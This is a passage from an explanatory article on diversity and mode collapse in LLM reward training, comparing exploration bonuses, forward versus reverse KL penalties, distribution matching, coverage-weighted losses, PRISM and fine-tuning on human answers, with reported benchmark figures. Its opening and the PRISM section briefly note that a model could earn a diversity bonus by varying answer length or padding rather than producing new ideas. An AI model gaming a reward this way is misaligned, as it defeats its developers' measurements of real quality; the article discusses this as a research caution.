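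The model might earn such a bonus without new ideas, just by varying the length of its answers, because embedding similarity depends partly on length. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) similarly warn in *Beyond Mode Collapse* that exploration bonuses can be "distracted by irrelevant novelty".

Instead of measuring variety, some developers reward the model when at least one of several attempts is right, even if none is excellent. *Beyond Mode Collapse* used two versions of this approach to train models on optimisation puzzles, such as finding a short route through a set of cities. The models produced valid solutions 56.0% and 62.7% of the time, compared with 55.7% for GRPO. But their average quality relative to a standard solver, counting invalid solutions as zero, was only 33.3% and 34.8%, compared with 38.4% for GRPO.

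### Rare answers and scoring errors

Making rare answers more common is risky when the quality score is wrong. Suppose a model gives each of ten good answers 9.9% of the time and each of 1,000 faulty answers 0.001% of the time, and the score mistakenly gives them all the same reward. The optimum of ordinary reward training keeps the original ratios, so 1% of answers are faulty. If training instead makes all 1,010 answers equally likely, about 99% are faulty.

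Real training would sample only some of the faulty answers, but it would give each one it found extra reward. With MARA at β = 0.1, a faulty answer would receive a reward of 1.92, while the good ones would receive 1. Learned rewards make the problem worse because they tend to be least accurate on unusual answers, which get the largest bonuses. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that greater diversity can preserve bad outputs if the reward doesn't penalise them enough.

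### Forward and reverse KL in experiments

Changing the direction of the KL penalty has given conflicting results, partly because researchers use the term "forward KL" for different procedures. The experiments that support the change come from *The Choice of Divergence*, which Li and colleagues first released in September 2025.

In one experiment, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters attempted each problem eight times before training. Problems it solved at least six times counted as mastered, and a correct answer to each was stored. The model was then trained on the other problems using only rewards, with no KL penalty. On the mastered problems, the only loss was the forward KL from the original model to the current one, estimated from the stored answers. Minimising this loss is the same as ordinary supervised training on those answers, so the model keeps training on answers it could already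 produce.

They trained the model to write database queries and tested it on Bird, which resembles the training problems, and on Spider, which is less familiar. The table gives pass@16 and the accuracy of one greedy answer, their measure of first-attempt accuracy:

| | Bird, one answer | Bird, pass@16 | Spider, one answer | Spider, pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 42.4% | 75.0% | 71.0% | 93.2% |
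| GRPO, no KL penalty | 58.5% | 67.7% | 73.0% | 80.6% |
| Reverse KL | 60.0% | 71.8% | 71.0% | 80.6% |
| Forward KL | 60.4% | 71.6% | 77.4% | 85.7% |

Forward and reverse KL did about equally well on Bird. Forward KL was clearly better on Spider, but it didn't restore the original model's pass@16. In mathematics, forward KL raised the average pass@k of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 65.4% to 70.4%, while reverse KL raised it to 68.0%. For Llama, the average fell from 55.1% to 54.4% with forward KL and to 49.6% with reverse KL.

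Rehearsal trains on stored answers from the original model, so it can reinforce an answer that the current model has stopped giving. It pulls the current model only roughly towards the original frequencies, because with one stored answer per problem, a solution that the original model used 1% of the time will usually be missing from the stored answers.

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, found that reverse KL worked better than forward KL for mathematics when they trained a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters. In one comparison, reverse KL was ahead on five of six benchmarks, with an average pass@16 of 52.4% against 47.8%. They suggest that forward KL kept the model's choices more random than is useful in mathematics. Subtracting a typical value from the penalty cut the gap to about 1.5 points, so the result depends on technical details as well as the direction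 of the KL.

The procedure also differed greatly from rehearsal, because Yao and colleagues computed the penalty token by token on the current model's own samples, with no stored answers from the original model. Suppose a coin lands tails 10% of the time before training and 0.1% of the time afterwards. True forward KL penalises this drop heavily, but an estimate from the trained coin's own tosses includes the penalty only when tails comes up, and 16 tosses produce no tails 98% of the time. Forward KL estimated this way therefore gives little protection to content that has nearly disappeared.

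Yao and colleagues got a bigger improvement on their largest model, which has 30 billion parameters, by changing how training assigns the reverse KL penalty. An early token affects everything after it, but GRPO usually penalises each token only for its own divergence from the reference model. Penalising each token for the divergence of the rest of the answer as well raised pass@16 on the AIME 2025 mathematics problems from 22% to 45%. But the same change lowered pass@16 from 51% to 42% on a 4-billion-parameter model.

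### Matching probabilities to rewards within a group

*Beyond Mode Collapse*, from May 2026, proposes a compromise called distribution matching. The model writes a group of answers, and each answer's reward sets its target share of the group:

target share of answer i = exp(rᵢ/α) / Σⱼ exp(rⱼ/α)

A second formula computes each answer's current share from the model's average log-probability per token for that answer. Training adds the squared difference between the current and target shares to GRPO's usual loss. With α = 1, which is within the range that worked best, four answers with rewards of 1, 1, 0.5 and 0 have target shares of 34%, 34%, 20% and 12%.

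Equally good answers therefore get equal shares, whatever their original frequencies. The researchers describe this as an approximation to forward KL, but the target includes only answers in the current group, so a mode that the model doesn't sample has no effect on the loss.

In their tests, the average quality of solutions to the optimisation puzzles rose from GRPO's 40.1% to 43.9% in text and from 38.4% to 43.1% with images. Average accuracy in mathematics rose from 42.5% to 44.5%. It is less clear that variety improved, because these scores measure how good the solutions are, not how many different ones the model can find. The entropy of the model's output was lower than with GRPO. The researchers interpret this as "structured diversity", but it could also mean that the model had become better at finding good solutions without becoming more varied.

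### Losses that favour coverage

Training on existing text avoids the sampling problem altogether, because the text can contain answers that the model never gives. Verine and colleagues change how much each part of this text counts, using three different losses:

- TruncR skips the texts to which the model already assigns the highest probability.
- λ-PR skips individual tokens that the model already predicts with enough confidence.
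- c-Div multiplies each token's log-loss by q^(1−a), where q is the model's probability for that token and a is a setting above 1.

At a = 1.4, a token with a probability of 1% counts about six times as much as one with a probability of 90%. This makes the model learn more from rare tokens, but it also changes the distribution that minimises the loss. Setting the slope of the weighted loss to zero shows that a model that could fit the data perfectly would learn q ∝ p^(1/a), the real distribution p at a temperature of a. A model of the 90/10 coin trained this way would produce tails 17% of the time instead of 10%. Any advantage over raising the temperature must therefore come from how imperfect models learn.

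Verine and colleagues fine-tuned models on human stories and estimated precision and coverage by comparing generated stories with real ones. For a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model, λ-PR raised coverage from 8.9% to 12.6% while precision stayed at about 81%. For a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, it raised coverage from 8.1% to 19.0%, but precision fell from 77.4% to 59.9%.

A user may be able to recover some of this lost precision by lowering the temperature of a high-coverage model. Researchers compared c-Div with ordinary training on short programming problems, using the temperature that gave each model its best coverage. For OLMo, c-Div had slightly higher coverage (50%, against 47% for ordinary training) and slightly better precision. The researchers also found that the new losses could be less stable in training.

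### Fine-tuning on varied answers

Changing the examples themselves has produced larger gains. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, collect many answers to each prompt from several models and then choose a varied subset. They describe each answer by a set of features, such as word sequences for mathematics or the cluster of similar stories it belongs to, and repeatedly add the answer with the most features not yet covered. (For mathematics, this rule could itself favour padding, since longer solutions contain more word sequences.)

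PRISM also adds random noise to the internal representation of special formatting tokens in the prompt, both in training and in use. The aim is for the model to associate different noise with different answers, so that new noise leads to a new kind of answer. The table gives results for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on story prompts. Variety is by embeddings and AI judges scored quality, both out of 100:

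| | Variety | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 30.2 | 36.1 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 30.9 | 43.7 |
| Noise with randomly chosen answers | 36.8 | 42.2 |
| Varied answers without noise | 40.1 | 41.8 |
| PRISM | 41.4 | 51.0 |
| Verbalized sampling, no further training | 42.1 | 42.3 |

Choosing varied answers alone produced most of the gain in variety, but without the noise, quality was slightly lower than after ordinary fine-tuning. Verbalized sampling, which only changes the prompt, produced slightly more variety than PRISM but much lower quality. In mathematics, a Llama model trained with PRISM solved seven of the 30 AIME 2024 problems within 64 attempts, compared with three after ordinary fine-tuning.

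PRISM can teach a model answers that it would never have found by itself, but only if one of the other models produced them. It also doesn't restore the original frequencies. If the training set contains four solutions to a problem, each counts equally, even if one had been a hundred times rarer than the others.

The most direct way to recover human frequencies is to train on what people wrote or chose. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, from September 2026, tested this on three large opinion surveys. Each model received a description of a demographic group and a survey question. The study then divided the chance that two of the model's answers would match by the chance that two people's answers would match. A ratio of 1 means the model is as varied as the people, and a ratio of 2 means it has half as many effective options as they do.

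Three of the four models began with typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. After fine-tuning on more than about 3,000 human answers, all four were within 10% of the human level on all three surveys. Fine-tuning on fewer answers could make the match worse. For the model that started closest to 1, the ratio rose to 2.2 on one survey before falling again.

The researchers also fine-tuned the same models on programs that people had submitted as solutions to coding problems. Two of the models initially wrote more varied programs than people did and two wrote less varied ones, and both pairs moved towards the human level. The measure of variety covered all generated programs with valid syntax, so it doesn't show whether the programs solved the problems.

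They prove that the gap between the model's and people's chances of a match is at most the square root of the forward KL from the human distribution to the model. A model that learns the human distribution well must therefore have about the right amount of variety. The reverse isn't true, because a coin that lands tails 90% of the time has the same chance of a match as one that lands heads 90% of the time.

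The ratio is also a poor measure of rare answers. If 90% of people give one answer and the other 10% are spread evenly over 100 rare ones, two people give the same answer 81.01% of the time. If a model gave only 50 of the rare answers, each twice as often, two of its answers would match 81.02% of the time. Its ratio would be almost exactly 1, despite the 50 missing answers.
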